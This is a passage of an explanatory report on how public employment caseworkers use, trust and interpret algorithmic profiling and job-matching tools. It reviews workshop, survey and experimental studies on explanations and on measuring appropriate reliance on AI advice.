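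The participants' own sample explanations mixed statistical patterns with causes. One said that, statistically, having no driving licence lowers the chances of finding a job in rural areas. Another, for the same sort of client, said that finding a job is harder because fewer workplaces are within reach. Software could derive the first explanation from past records. The second adds a cause, which is very likely true and which a caseworker would probably find more useful because she can discuss it with the client. But a program that produced such explanations automatically would be adding reasons that its forecast can't support, and some of them would be wrong.

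A counterfactual explanation would answer the question about improving the prediction. Mazzine and colleagues (2021) explored these explanations using more than 12 million job adverts and 3.5 million CVs from VDAB, the public employment service in Flanders. They identified eight uses for counterfactuals in employment, including giving individuals career advice and looking for bias in a model.

The Estonian participants wanted to use explanations for career advice. They wanted OTT to show that a client's lack of a driving licence lowers her chances and to recommend that she get one. That advice has the same weakness as paying for a forklift course because a forklift licence raises the score. If people with driving licences also tend to have had steadier jobs, getting a licence might raise the client's forecast by ten points but her real chance by only five.

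### Text that fits into the action plan

In the afternoon the participants drew their solutions on paper, and the two groups produced similar designs. Both kept the existing OTT screen. Clicking a factor would open a small window with a sentence or two explaining it, plus a suggestion for improving a negative factor or building on a positive one. Another click would copy the explanation and the suggestion into the client's action plan.

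All five wanted text rather than graphics. Their software already showed them plenty of graphics, some hard to interpret, and they said they worked faster with words. They could also use text in conversation with a client. They wanted the window to stay closed until they needed it, and to be able to tell OTT when it had missed something.

These wishes are sensible for caseworkers who have six to eight meetings a day. But a caseworker who opens explanations only when she needs one will mostly open them when a forecast surprises her, so she won't examine a wrong forecast that matches her expectations.

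Copying text straight into the plan also means that the client will read it. One of the participants' samples described a 19-year-old client as being "in the red zone" because of age and lack of work experience. A colleague would understand that as shorthand, but the client reading it in an email might take it as a judgment of them.

Weitz and colleagues suspect that the participants preferred text because it took less mental effort while OTT was still fairly new. They suggest longer explanations during training, then shorter text or graphics once people know the tool. They would also use training to explain how OTT works, and leave the reasons for a particular forecast for the meeting with the client. They didn't test either idea in the workshop, but dividing the explanations this way is practical because caseworkers won't want to learn how random forests work while a client is waiting.

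### Trusted in the office, left out of the meeting

The participants said they trusted OTT, but they rarely used its output when talking to clients. One said she would not mention a prediction she couldn't explain, because "this won't make a good impression on my client". They worried that relying on the forecasts would damage their relationships with clients, which they considered essential to their work.

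This is the gap between trust and reliance in a real office. It suggests that an explanation can help a caseworker who already believes the forecast, by giving her an answer when Marta asks, "Why only 20%?"

Her belief rests on rather weak grounds, however. The participants trusted OTT because they trusted its developers and its output mostly agreed with their own judgement. Agreement doesn't show that either is right. If both OTT and the caseworkers underestimate older jobseekers, they will agree about Marta and both be wrong.

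The same goes for their views on fairness. Participants suspected that OTT might give too much weight to negative factors, but had no strong concerns. One said fairness wasn't a problem because staff decide how to use the tool. That is reassuring only if staff can recognise an unfair forecast, which they may struggle to do, since both groups had just chosen "we don't know how to interpret this" as the problem most worth solving.

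Five people from one department are too small a sample to represent caseworkers across Estonia or in other countries. The participants also struggled to describe their problems with OTT, so the researchers offered them terms from the literature: explainability, trust, fairness, control and ethics. This may be partly why they asked for explanations.

The day itself seems to have helped participants understand OTT. At the end, one said she understood better how it supported her and thought she would use it more. Another said she now knew why she was supposed to use it. The only new explanations at that point were paper sketches, so these changes probably came from the conversation about the tool. A good course might therefore give caseworkers some of the understanding an agency wants them to have, before it pays for a redesign of the screen.

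### Telling someone that his chances are 41%

Older work from Flanders shows why a caseworker might hesitate to show a client the screen. Klewais's undated slides about VDAB's software, *Deep learning and AI for better skills matching*, include an example of what the system could display about Jan, a jobseeker who wants to work in healthcare. In the example, Jan has "only" a 41% chance of finding work within 140 days, and his age and level of education are a disadvantage.

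That answer to "why" is short and in plain words, much as the Estonian participants wanted. But Jan can't change his age, and changing his level of education could take years. He leaves the meeting knowing that his prospects are poor but not how to improve them.

In *Supporting Job Mediator and Job Seeker through an Actionable Dashboard*, Charleer, Gutiérrez and Verbert (2019) warn that unrealistic suggestions and misread predictions can lead to bad decisions or discourage the jobseeker. They explored an interactive dashboard that displays the predictions and recommendations, with the caseworker there to help interpret them.

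A dashboard seems very different from what the Estonian caseworkers asked for five years later, but the two formats suit different moments. Two people can explore a chart together during a meeting, while a sentence is more convenient when the caseworker has to write up what they agreed afterwards.

### What recruiters ask for

The Estonian and Flemish studies deal wholly or partly with predictions of unemployment. The detailed evidence on what people want from explanations of individual job matches comes from private recruitment. For *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives, whom they found with help from the Dutch agency Randstad.

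Each person saw three kinds of explanation for matches between candidates and vacancies on a Chinese recruitment site. One was a text that ChatGPT wrote from the model's output, another was a bar chart of the most important factors, and the third was a graph, a diagram of lines connecting the candidate to the vacancy through past jobs, skills and similar people.

The candidates wanted a short text with the essentials, such as salary and location, at the top. The recruiters also chose text, but wanted possible deal-breakers first, such as commuting time or a missing minimum requirement. One recruiter liked a longer text because it gave her more to talk about, while the other thought three short paragraphs would do. The company representatives preferred a simplified version of the graph. They could follow its connections at a glance, whereas they had to read the text several times.

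Nobody liked the bar chart, but it was a poor example of feature attribution. It showed the importance of individual vacancies and other candidates that the participants had never heard of. One candidate said a chart of her own skills would be useful, for instance if it showed that her Excel experience mattered and her ability to drive a truck didn't. She objected to what the bars showed, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a clearer feature attribution would work.

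Caseworkers and recruiters need partly different things from an explanation. A recruiter wants talking points because he has to convince both the candidate and the company. A caseworker may be talking to someone who risks losing benefits by refusing a job, so a list of selling points could easily turn into pressure. She also needs the reasons against a match, which for the night picker's post would be Marta's back and the 4 a.m. start.

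Deal-breakers also mean something different to the caseworker, because she can't move on to another candidate. If a job is too far away for Marta, the caseworker has to ask whether anything could change, such as the shift, the bus route or the travel allowance. The Estonian question about how a client could improve therefore matters more in her job than in his.

A company representative does the reverse of a caseworker's task, filling one vacancy from perhaps hundreds of applicants. The candidates' wishes are probably the best guide to what a caseworker should pass on to a jobseeker, but only a rough one, because there were just two candidates.

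Much of what the candidates and recruiters asked for was facts about the job, such as salary, location and commuting time, rather than an explanation of the recommendation. A screen could show all of these facts and the user would still not know why the program ranked that job first. People might well be satisfied with that, and the facts might be enough for checking a match, since the recruiters said they would always want to compare the recommendation with the CV and the advert.

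### Would the explanation they want help them decide?

The German, Estonian and 2023 Dutch studies asked people what they wanted from explanations but did not measure whether explanations improved anyone's decisions. The Dutch researchers also picked examples that looked sensible, so their participants had no obviously bad match to catch. One candidate said of the text, "if I had any doubts, the explanation would take those away". Removing doubts is helpful only when the match is good.

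*Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) reports a small follow-up experiment by the same team, in which 30 candidates, recruiters and company representatives saw both real explanations and ones with randomised importance scores. Candidates and recruiters again preferred text. Yet the real explanations didn't lead to significantly better or faster choices than the random ones, and people who relied mainly on the text noticed little difference between them. The wording changed only slightly, for example from "very important" to "somewhat important", while the charts made the difference easier to see. With ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and none of the participants was a public caseworker. Still, it shows that people can prefer a format in which they fail to notice that the reasons are wrong.

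That could easily happen to Marta's caseworker. Suppose the tool recommends the night picker's post and adds, "Marta has eleven years of warehouse experience and is looking for warehouse work." The sentence is accurate, takes three seconds to read and is easy to paste into the action plan. "This ranking does not consider health or working hours" would give her no reason to send Marta to the depot and nothing to paste. In an interview she would probably choose the first explanation, even though the second is more likely to make her open the advert and see that the job involves heavy lifting.

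How much weight a caseworker's preference deserves depends on what the explanation is for. She is a good judge of whether it will help her answer a client's questions, because she knows which words she can use and which would embarrass her. But she can't tell from reading an explanation whether it would help her catch a bad recommendation, because she doesn't know which errors she would have missed.

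## What makes caseworkers trust or distrust a system?

An explanation can't help a caseworker who ignores the tool altogether, as Swiss caseworkers did in a 2005 experiment that tracked how they used one at work. The experiment provides good evidence of their behavior but little evidence of their reasons. Survey experiments with German caseworkers, and a workshop and interviews in Denmark, provide more evidence of caseworkers' views and reasons, but they measure attitudes rather than reliance.

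### The Swiss tool that caseworkers ignored

Swiss caseworkers assign jobseekers to labour market programmes, such as courses and work placements, and a jobseeker who doesn't comply can lose benefits. In 2005 the government decided to pilot Statistically Assisted Programme Selection (SAPS), software to help caseworkers choose programmes, according to *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

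SAPS predicted how a jobseeker would fare in the labour market after each programme, then suggested the programme with the best forecast. In a made-up example, SAPS might have estimated Marta's chance of finding work at 22% after a computer course and 31% after a work placement, rather than giving a single figure of 20%, and so recommended the placement. SAPS was closer to job matching than most profiling is, because it gave the caseworker a suggestion she could act on, although she couldn't check it against a job advert.

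*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) evaluated the pilot as a randomised experiment. A randomly chosen half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices had SAPS, and the other half worked without it. The pilot ran in 21 offices from May to December, with a sample of 35,390 jobseekers. Caseworkers who had SAPS could still choose any programme, and they largely ignored its suggestions.

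This is strong evidence about reliance, but it doesn't show whether the suggestions were any good. If following SAPS raised a jobseeker's chance of finding work by 5 percentage points, but caseworkers changed their choice because of it in only one case in twenty, the average gain across all their jobseekers would be 0.25 points. With about 17,700 jobseekers in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference twice that size, so the trial would have looked much the same whether SAPS was excellent or useless.

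One possible reason caseworkers ignored the forecast is that their aims differed. J-PAL reports that some focused on getting people into work quickly and others on finding them a good match. If Marta's caseworker wants a job that will spare her back, a forecast of how soon she will find any job is not much use.

The Swiss caseworkers' hostility was not unusual. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* mentions similar systems in Australia, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, and says that caseworkers "seem to have been hostile to such systems in every case". This is an impression from 2009, not a measurement. The Estonian consultants, who trusted their tool partly because they trusted its developers, are a more recent exception. Still, one badly designed program can't explain hostility in so many countries.

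### Separating one feature from the rest

We can't tell from SAPS which feature put caseworkers off. They might have disliked the statistics, the extra screen or the feeling of being second-guessed, and SAPS introduced all three at once. Survey experiments can separate such causes by varying them one at a time, or by varying several at random.

*Are case managers willing to entrust counseling tasks to artificial intelligence?* (Dietz, Osiander and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that willingness depends on how much discretion the task involves, the role of contact with the client, and the caseworker's attitude to technology. Checking whether Marta's forklift licence meets an employer's requirement takes little discretion, while judging whether she is too discouraged to finish a course takes a lot and probably requires talking to her.

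If caseworkers object to a system because of the task it performs, the agency should probably leave that task to them, but if they object because they dislike technology in general, training might change their minds.

The same team's *Biased by Design?* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which a representative sample of caseworkers at Germany's Federal Employment Agency compared pairs of hypothetical decision-support systems that differed in several features. SOCIUM, the Bremen research centre where one of the team works, summarises the study in its *Latest News*.

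In a typical conjoint experiment, a caseworker chooses between two systems whose features a computer has assigned at random. One system might give reasons for its advice, save ten minutes per case and leave the decision to the caseworker. The other might give no reasons, save twenty minutes and be mandatory. A single choice reveals little, because any of the three features could explain it. Over thousands of pairs, though, the systems that give reasons will save about as much time on average as those that don't, and will be mandatory about as often. If caseworkers still choose the systems that give reasons more often, by more than chance would produce, the reasons must be responsible. Researchers call this difference in how often people choose a system the average marginal component effect.

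The table shows made-up results for two features. Each figure is the share of times caseworkers chose a system of that kind when it appeared in a pair.

| | No reasons given | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker must follow the advice | 28% | 42% |
| Caseworker may ignore the advice | 64% | 66% |

On average, caseworkers chose optional systems 65% of the time and mandatory ones 35%, a difference of 30 points. They chose systems that gave reasons for their recommendations 54% of the time and systems that didn't 46%, a difference of 8 points. That 8-point difference is the average of a 14-point gain for mandatory systems and a 2-point gain for optional ones, so reasons mattered to these caseworkers mainly when they had to follow the advice.

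The size of an effect also depends on which versions the researchers compare. Saving two minutes per case will look unimportant next to a detailed explanation, but saving an hour might matter more than the explanation.

In the real experiment, the German caseworkers appreciated algorithmic support but firmly rejected any obligation to follow it. Obligation therefore has some of the best experimental support of any possible cause of distrust. Transparency may still have been important, because a feature can matter mainly in combination with another, as in the made-up table.

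The evidence on transparency is clearer for the general public. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, a conjoint study of government algorithms, participants preferred systems that explained decisions, gave notice and a hearing, and involved a human. But these participants were judging how government should treat people like them. Caseworkers who have to read explanations all day may value explanations differently.

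*Biased by Design?* also tested whether caseworkers would choose designs that shift the risks of the technology onto jobseekers, such as a system that saves staff an hour but makes more mistakes about the people they advise. SOCIUM reports that they did not. They balanced professional standards and service to clients while keeping the work efficient. This counts against the view that caseworkers only want to protect their own comfort, although their survey choices did not affect their workload. They might be more tempted by the time savings on a busy day.

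German caseworkers have a practical reason to guard their discretion. Freier and Senghaas's *Arbeitsvermittlung zwischen Nachhaltigkeit und Abbildbarkeit* draws on interviews and group discussions with placement staff who had been given more discretion. The staff used it to treat jobseekers as individuals and build trust with them, and mandatory advice would make that harder.

Some of the German Federal Employment Agency's current software already leaves staff in control. Its list of AI tools (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026) includes a program that transfers details from job adverts into the placement system. Placement staff can confirm or correct the program's suggestions. This kind of AI is much easier to accept than SAPS because the right answer is usually in the advert.

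### What Danish caseworkers would hand over

Danish caseworkers also wanted advice more than automated decisions. In October 2019, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with the Danish Association of Social Workers, which they describe in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021). Of the 35 to 40 caseworkers who took part, nine or ten had worked in job centres.

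The caseworkers discussed a fictional 40-year-old jobseeker with two children, an IT education, arthritis and early signs of depression. During the story, she goes from ready for a job to ready only for activities such as an internship. After discussing four decisions in groups, they voted individually on what an algorithm should be allowed to do.

| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
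|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Start an internship gently | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move her to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Requesting medical records was the only decision that more than one participant would hand over to the system. Many participants saw it as routine, because some groups of jobseekers have to provide records anyway. Participants most resisted handing over the last decision, where the caseworker has to judge what a health evaluation means for someone's ability to work. This fits the idea that caseworkers are less willing to delegate tasks that need discretion.

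Flügge and colleagues found that caseworkers wanted not only discretion but also advice they could use to persuade managers and jobseekers. The job centre pays for medical evaluations and management has to approve the cost, so an algorithm's recommendation could support a caseworker's request for one. One participant imagined telling a jobseeker that most people in the same situation had benefited from the internship on offer.

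An agency shouldn't mistake that enthusiasm for trust in the tool's output. A caseworker who wants backing for a request has already made up her mind, and she may well cite the output only when it supports her decision.

Danish job centres already had a tool that estimated a newly unemployed person's risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers struggled to understand it, and its purpose was unclear to both them and jobseekers. Yet workshop participants said they would welcome an estimate of how likely someone was to complete an internship.

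So the caseworkers didn't object to prediction itself. The internship estimate would help with a decision they have to make that week. But if Marta's risk of long-term unemployment is 70%, her caseworker still has to choose between a course, a placement and another round of applications, and the risk figure doesn't indicate which would be best.

### When a simple decision stops being simple

After the workshop, the researchers held hour-long interviews with four caseworkers and a manager, conducted shorter telephone interviews, and observed six meetings with jobseekers. Even requesting medical records turned out to be complicated when caseworkers talked about real people.

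An algorithm could correctly identify when the law requires a medical record and still request an optional one at the wrong moment. One caseworker had recently met a client in a psychiatric hospital shortly before the client's discharge. She would normally request the medical record first in such a case, but a diagnosis may still be under way, and it may be unclear how far the illness explains the unemployment. Another caseworker at the workshop pointed out that a person might have lost a job through downsizing or a quarrel with the boss, so the record may not be the right place to start. A jobseeker might also take the request as a sign of distrust, making it harder to work together.

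None of the 23 people who voted on medical records ruled out using an algorithm. The interviews suggest they might have been more cautious if they had been thinking of a particular client, and Flügge and colleagues treat the votes with caution. The German conjoint experiment has a similar weakness, since its participants were also judging systems they had never used.

One interview shows how hard it would be for a model to learn from an office's records. A caseworker was advising a woman who had used cannabis for several years. Under the rules, neither her drug use nor her treatment exempted her from requirements such as applying for two jobs a week. The caseworker still registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could concentrate on starting treatment. The caseworker expected that she would otherwise miss her treatment or fail to turn up at the job centre, which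 could lead to a sanction.

A model trained on those records would treat the entry as evidence of illness. It might learn that people on sick leave do well after treatment, or that they take a long time to find work, when some of them were never on sick leave for the usual reasons. The caseworker knows what the entry means because she made it, and her colleagues might know from her notes or from asking her. Danish casework involves a lot of this kind of cooperation, which a table of codes and dates doesn't capture.

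Workshop participants also worried about how a tool would change the way they work. One compared the effect to finding your way around Copenhagen after years of relying on GPS, and feared that "we will lose some of our professionalism". Another thought caseworkers would talk to each other less if software gave the advice they now get from colleagues. Some feared that people responsible for up to 50 jobseekers would accept the easy answer.

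Higher accuracy wouldn't remove the GPS worry. The better the directions, the less anyone practises finding the way without them.

Another participant wanted software to point out, for example, that a jobseeker had failed to complete any of nine internships, but he didn't want the comment archived. "I am still the caseworker," he said. He didn't explain why he objected to archiving, but a stored warning could be used against the jobseeker later, or against a caseworker who ignored it. These comments show that some Danish caseworkers have such worries, but not how common the worries are or whether they would stop anyone from using a good tool.

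### Are caseworkers wrong to distrust the tools?

One reading is that caseworkers resist tools they don't understand and trust their own judgement too much. If so, agencies should inform and train them. The confusion over the Danish risk score supports this view, and German caseworkers themselves believed that a proper introduction would win over sceptical colleagues.

The Swiss experiment may support it too. If a caseworker knows something about Marta that SAPS doesn't, she has a reason to reject its suggestion for Marta, but not its suggestion for the next person. Caseworkers relying on such private knowledge should have rejected some suggestions and followed others. They ignored nearly all of them, which looks more like a judgement about the tool.

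That judgement could still have been sensible. Opening another program takes time, and a caseworker who finds nothing useful in the first twenty suggestions has good reason to stop looking. She may also have wanted a different outcome from the one SAPS predicted.

The other reading is that caseworkers correctly see that the tool lacks information they have, as in the cannabis case and with Marta's back. If so, training them to trust the tool more would make their decisions worse. An agency would do better to improve the data or limit the tool to cases where the records contain most of what matters.

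But having more information than the tool has doesn't guarantee a better decision. Marta's caseworker may notice that she seems tired and quiet, conclude that she isn't ready for office work, and leave the dispatcher's post off the list, when perhaps she just slept badly. The tool couldn't make that mistake because it has no information about how she seemed.

Some objections fit neither reading. A caseworker can fully understand a tool, agree that it is accurate, and still worry about losing her skills or refuse to let it overrule her. Neither training nor better data would address these objections. The German results suggest that making the advice optional would be a cheaper first step. This may win caseworkers' approval without getting them to use the tool, since they ignored SAPS, which was optional.

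### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from cases where the caseworker's choice differs from the tool's suggestion. An agency could record the caseworker's choice before she sees the suggestion. When the two differ, the agency could pick at random which one to offer the jobseeker.

Suppose this produces 2,000 disagreements, with 1,000 jobseekers offered the tool's choice and 1,000 the caseworker's. If 400 people in the first group and 340 in the second are in work a year later, the tool made better choices on average, and the caseworkers were wrong to distrust it in these cases. If the figures are reversed, the caseworkers were right. The agency should also check wages, health and whether the jobs last, because otherwise it could rate the tool highly for pushing people into the first job available.

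The caseworker would need a veto, because an experiment doesn't justify sending Marta to lift heavy boxes. But the cases the caseworker vetoes are probably the ones where her knowledge is most valuable, so leaving them out would make the tool look better than it is. The agency could at least count the vetoes, record the reasons for them, and ask other caseworkers whether they agree.

The tool might also do better for people with simple work histories and worse for people with health problems, a difference the averages would not show. Both readings would then be right, but about different jobseekers, and the agency could tell caseworkers which suggestions to treat with more suspicion.

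Past records offer an easier test. Lechner and Smith, in *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*, used Swiss administrative data from 1998 to investigate whether caseworkers assigned people to the programmes that would most improve their chances of finding work. They compared people who looked alike in the data but went to different programmes. The data were unusually detailed, but a caseworker might still have sent two apparently identical people to different programmes because she knew something that wasn't in the records. The two people would then not really be alike, a problem that assigning people by lottery avoids.

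A second experiment could test training directly. The agency would train a random half of its caseworkers, then show everyone a mix of suggestions that it already knows to be good or bad. Suppose untrained caseworkers accept 50% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones. If trained caseworkers accept 70% of the good ones and still only 20% of the bad, ignorance was part of the problem and training helped. If they accept 70% of the good ones and 40% of the bad, training has made them more trusting but no better at telling the two apart.

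## Do explanations help people tell good job matches from bad ones?

Explanations, like training, should be judged by whether they make caseworkers better at telling good suggestions from bad ones or only more trusting. To measure this, researchers need to know what a caseworker would have decided on her own, what the software recommended, and which was right.

### Counting two kinds of mistake

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to measure how well people tell good advice from bad. Each participant decides alone, sees the advice, then decides again. The first decision matters because people can agree with advice without relying on it. If Marta's caseworker was already going to put forward the dispatcher's post, her agreement with a tool that recommends the same post doesn't show whether she relies on the tool.

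The measure leaves out the cases where person and system agreed from the start. It consists of two rates:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

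Underreliance lowers the rate at which people accept good recommendations, and overreliance lowers the rate at which they reject bad ones. Someone who always follows the system scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so both rates are needed to judge how well people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Suppose a caseworker judges whether each of 100 vacancies suits a jobseeker. On her own she gets 60 right, and the tool gets 70 right. When they agree, she keeps her answer. Her two rates are 0.8 and 0.4 without explanations, and 0.9 and 0.2 with them.

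| Who is right at the start | Cases | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the tool | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Only the caseworker | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 71 |

With explanations, the caseworker follows the tool in 43 of the 50 disagreements, up from 36. She gains three right answers but loses four, though her manager might see the increased agreement as a success.

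The total doesn't show how much her judgement has suffered. If she had chosen at random the 36 disagreements in which to follow the tool, she would have got about 67 answers right, so her own judgement added about five. Choosing 43 at random would have given her nearly 69, so her judgement now adds only about two. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives a quick measure of this, which falls from 0.2 to 0.1. At zero, she would follow the tool equally often whether it was right or wrong.

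With a better tool, explanations could raise the caseworker's total even though they made her worse at spotting the tool's mistakes. Suppose only the tool is right in 35 cases and only the caseworker is right in 15. With the same two pairs of rates, her total rises from 74 to 74.5 when she gets explanations.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose counting reliance as appropriate if the person and the system together do better than either does alone. In the table, the caseworker meets this standard with or without explanations, since 72 and 71 are both higher than the tool's 70. The standard is useful for deciding whether to keep a human in the process, but it can't show whether the explanations helped her.

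### What happened when researchers used the measure

Schemmer and colleagues tested this on a task unrelated to jobs. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews with advice from a program, and half the participants also saw which words had influenced the program. The researchers chose the reviews so that the program was wrong on half of them.

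The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant increase. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. The explanations therefore seem to have helped people accept correct advice without making them much more likely to accept wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because those participants also rejected 70% of right advice, so they were mostly sticking to their own judgement whatever the advice. Participants with explanations rejected about 69% of wrong advice and 61% of right advice, a modest improvement in telling the two apart.

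Even then they got only 56.3% of the reviews right, when random guessing would get 50%. Their trust in the program was almost the same with explanations (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45). A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

Other experiments have produced mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list ten tests from five earlier studies. Explanations improved reliance in three, made it worse in three and had no effect in four. Feature attributions for individual cases appear in all three groups, so the type of explanation can't alone explain the differences.

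The trade-off in the made-up table occurs in practice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found it in an experiment outside job matching. People who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Each difference could be anywhere from about 1% or less to 25% or more, so the direction is clearer than the size.

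*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the total for appropriate reliance can mislead. Adding plain-language explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People seem to have just followed the advice a little more often.

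Whether an explanation can help depends on the kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may be able to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. For example, if a matching tool always confuses forklift licences with lorry licences, a caseworker who sees "lorry licence" among the reasons for a match can learn to check it. But a breakdown of Marta's score won't show that the haulage firm filled the job yesterday.

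### Most job matches never get an answer

The hotel experiment worked because the researchers knew which reviews were fake. Nobody has a similar record of which job matches are good. An agency learns how a match turns out only if the jobseeker applies, and whether the job suits her only if she gets it.

Suppose the tool recommends the stock controller's post at the hospital, but Marta's caseworker prefers the dispatcher's post and Marta applies for it. If she gets it, the caseworker made a reasonable choice, but we don't know whether the hospital would have hired her or whether she would have been happier there. If she doesn't get it, we still don't know whether the tool was right. Calculating either rate requires knowing how both options would have turned out, and a jobseeker usually tries only one.

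The records are also more complete for one kind of mistake than the other. Forwarding a bad match leaves evidence, such as a rejected application or a job that ends after three weeks, but dismissing a good match leaves none. An agency that studied only its own records would find plenty of overreliance and hardly any underreliance, and might wrongly tell its staff to override the tool more often.

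Counting every vacancy without a hire as a bad match would be even worse. If only two recommendations in 10,000 led to a hire, a caseworker who rejected everything would be scored as right more than 99.9% of the time.

A match can also be good in one sense and bad in another, so a caseworker's score depends on which definition is used. Suppose the 72 right answers in the table were judged by whether the jobseeker would still be in the job after a year, and that in five of the eight cases where the caseworker correctly held firm, the employer would have hired the jobseeker but the job wouldn't have lasted. If the agency now defines a good match as one that leads to a hire, the tool was right in those five cases and she was wrong to reject them. Her rates drop from 0.8 and 0.4 to about 0.69 and 0.2, and her total drops from 72 to 67, even though her decisions haven't changed.

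The measure also fits a yes-or-no question better than a list of vacancies. With a list, the caseworker and the tool can both be wrong at first, and talking about a bad suggestion may lead her to a third vacancy that suits Marta. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because they consider them collaboration rather than reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how people measure reliance, reports that other researchers count them. It describes the two rates as part of one of three main approaches and notes that there is little research on whether any of the three is valid across fields.

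Researchers who study job matching therefore have to find a substitute for the missing answers about which matches were good. Some use a recruitment website's records or a panel of judges. Others ask about trust or understanding, which they can do without knowing whether a match was good.

### Trust after a bad match

*The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* (Hannibal et al., 2025) describes an online experiment on trust in JobMatcher, a mock-up of a job recommender. The researchers built a trust violation into a job match, that is, a reason for users to trust the system less. They then gave different groups different explanations of the violation.

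The explanations had only a limited effect on trust in the algorithm or on understanding of the match. One possible reason is that a bad match is stronger evidence about the tool than the explanation that follows it. Suppose a tool recommends a job with heavy lifting to Marta, who has a bad back, and the explanation shows that it had no information about her back. Her caseworker now understands the mistake, but she also knows the tool is likely to make similar mistakes, so she has good reason not to trust it more than before.

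Hannibal and colleagues also point to a problem with measuring trust in software. People differ in how far they see an AI as an agent that acts for itself, and this can affect their answers to questions about trust. Trust also has a moral side, so a caseworker may believe that a tool ranks vacancies accurately and still find it odd to say that it has Marta's interests at heart.

The experiment measured trust and understanding, so it can't show whether the explanations would have improved anyone's decisions. It is also weak evidence about caseworkers, because they can judge a tool by the matches it has made over months, whereas the participants were new to JobMatcher.

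### Feeling informed and being informed

Even if trust barely changed, explanations may have improved understanding. Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested this in *Explained, yet misunderstood* with 410 human resources (HR) managers in Germany, using a dashboard that ranks job applicants. They modelled the dashboard on a commercial product that showed a top candidate with a grade of A but a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and did not explain why.

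All the managers first saw the dashboard without an explanation, then saw one of three versions with an explanation. One version listed the features that mattered, another gave counterfactuals under the heading "What if?", and the third described the general criteria the model uses to rank people.

Kalff and Simbeck measured how informed the managers felt by asking them how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful the dashboard was, and whether they could act on it. They tested how informed the managers actually were by giving them five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", to answer with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

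All three explanations made the managers feel slightly better informed. When the researchers grouped the managers by self-reported knowledge of AI, the improvement was statistically significant only for those reporting moderate or high knowledge. The managers' test scores showed a quite different pattern from how informed they felt. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five before and after they saw the explanation, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

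| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Guessing among three options would give about 1.7 correct answers, so nobody did very well. The description of the ranking criteria is the most worrying case because it made managers with medium or high AI knowledge feel better informed while lowering their scores.

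The one large gain, from 1.98 to 3.35, is probably overstated. Managers with high AI knowledge in the other two groups started at 2.29 and 2.48 with the same plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and suspect that this group was unusual. If this group had started at the average of the other two, the gain would have been about 1.0 instead of 1.4. That would still be the biggest improvement in the table, so a list of important features may well help some people.

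The order of the dashboards is a problem too. Everyone saw the plain version first, and no group saw it twice. Some of the lower scores might come from managers getting bored answering questions about the same screen, although boredom doesn't explain why one group improved so much.

The labels "low" and "high" also need some caution because the managers rated their own knowledge. Those who rated it highest had the lowest scores on the plain dashboard in all three groups, which Kalff and Simbeck interpret as overconfidence. If an agency let its most confident caseworkers decide whether an explanation was clear, it could easily pick a bad one.

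These findings are more relevant to caseworkers than findings from a random online sample, because HR managers are also professionals without technical training who have to interpret a ranking. But HR managers choose among applicants for an employer, and the experiment didn't ask them to choose anyone, so it doesn't show whether understanding a dashboard helps people make good decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's opinions of explanations nor their results on simplified test tasks predicted how well they did on actual decisions.

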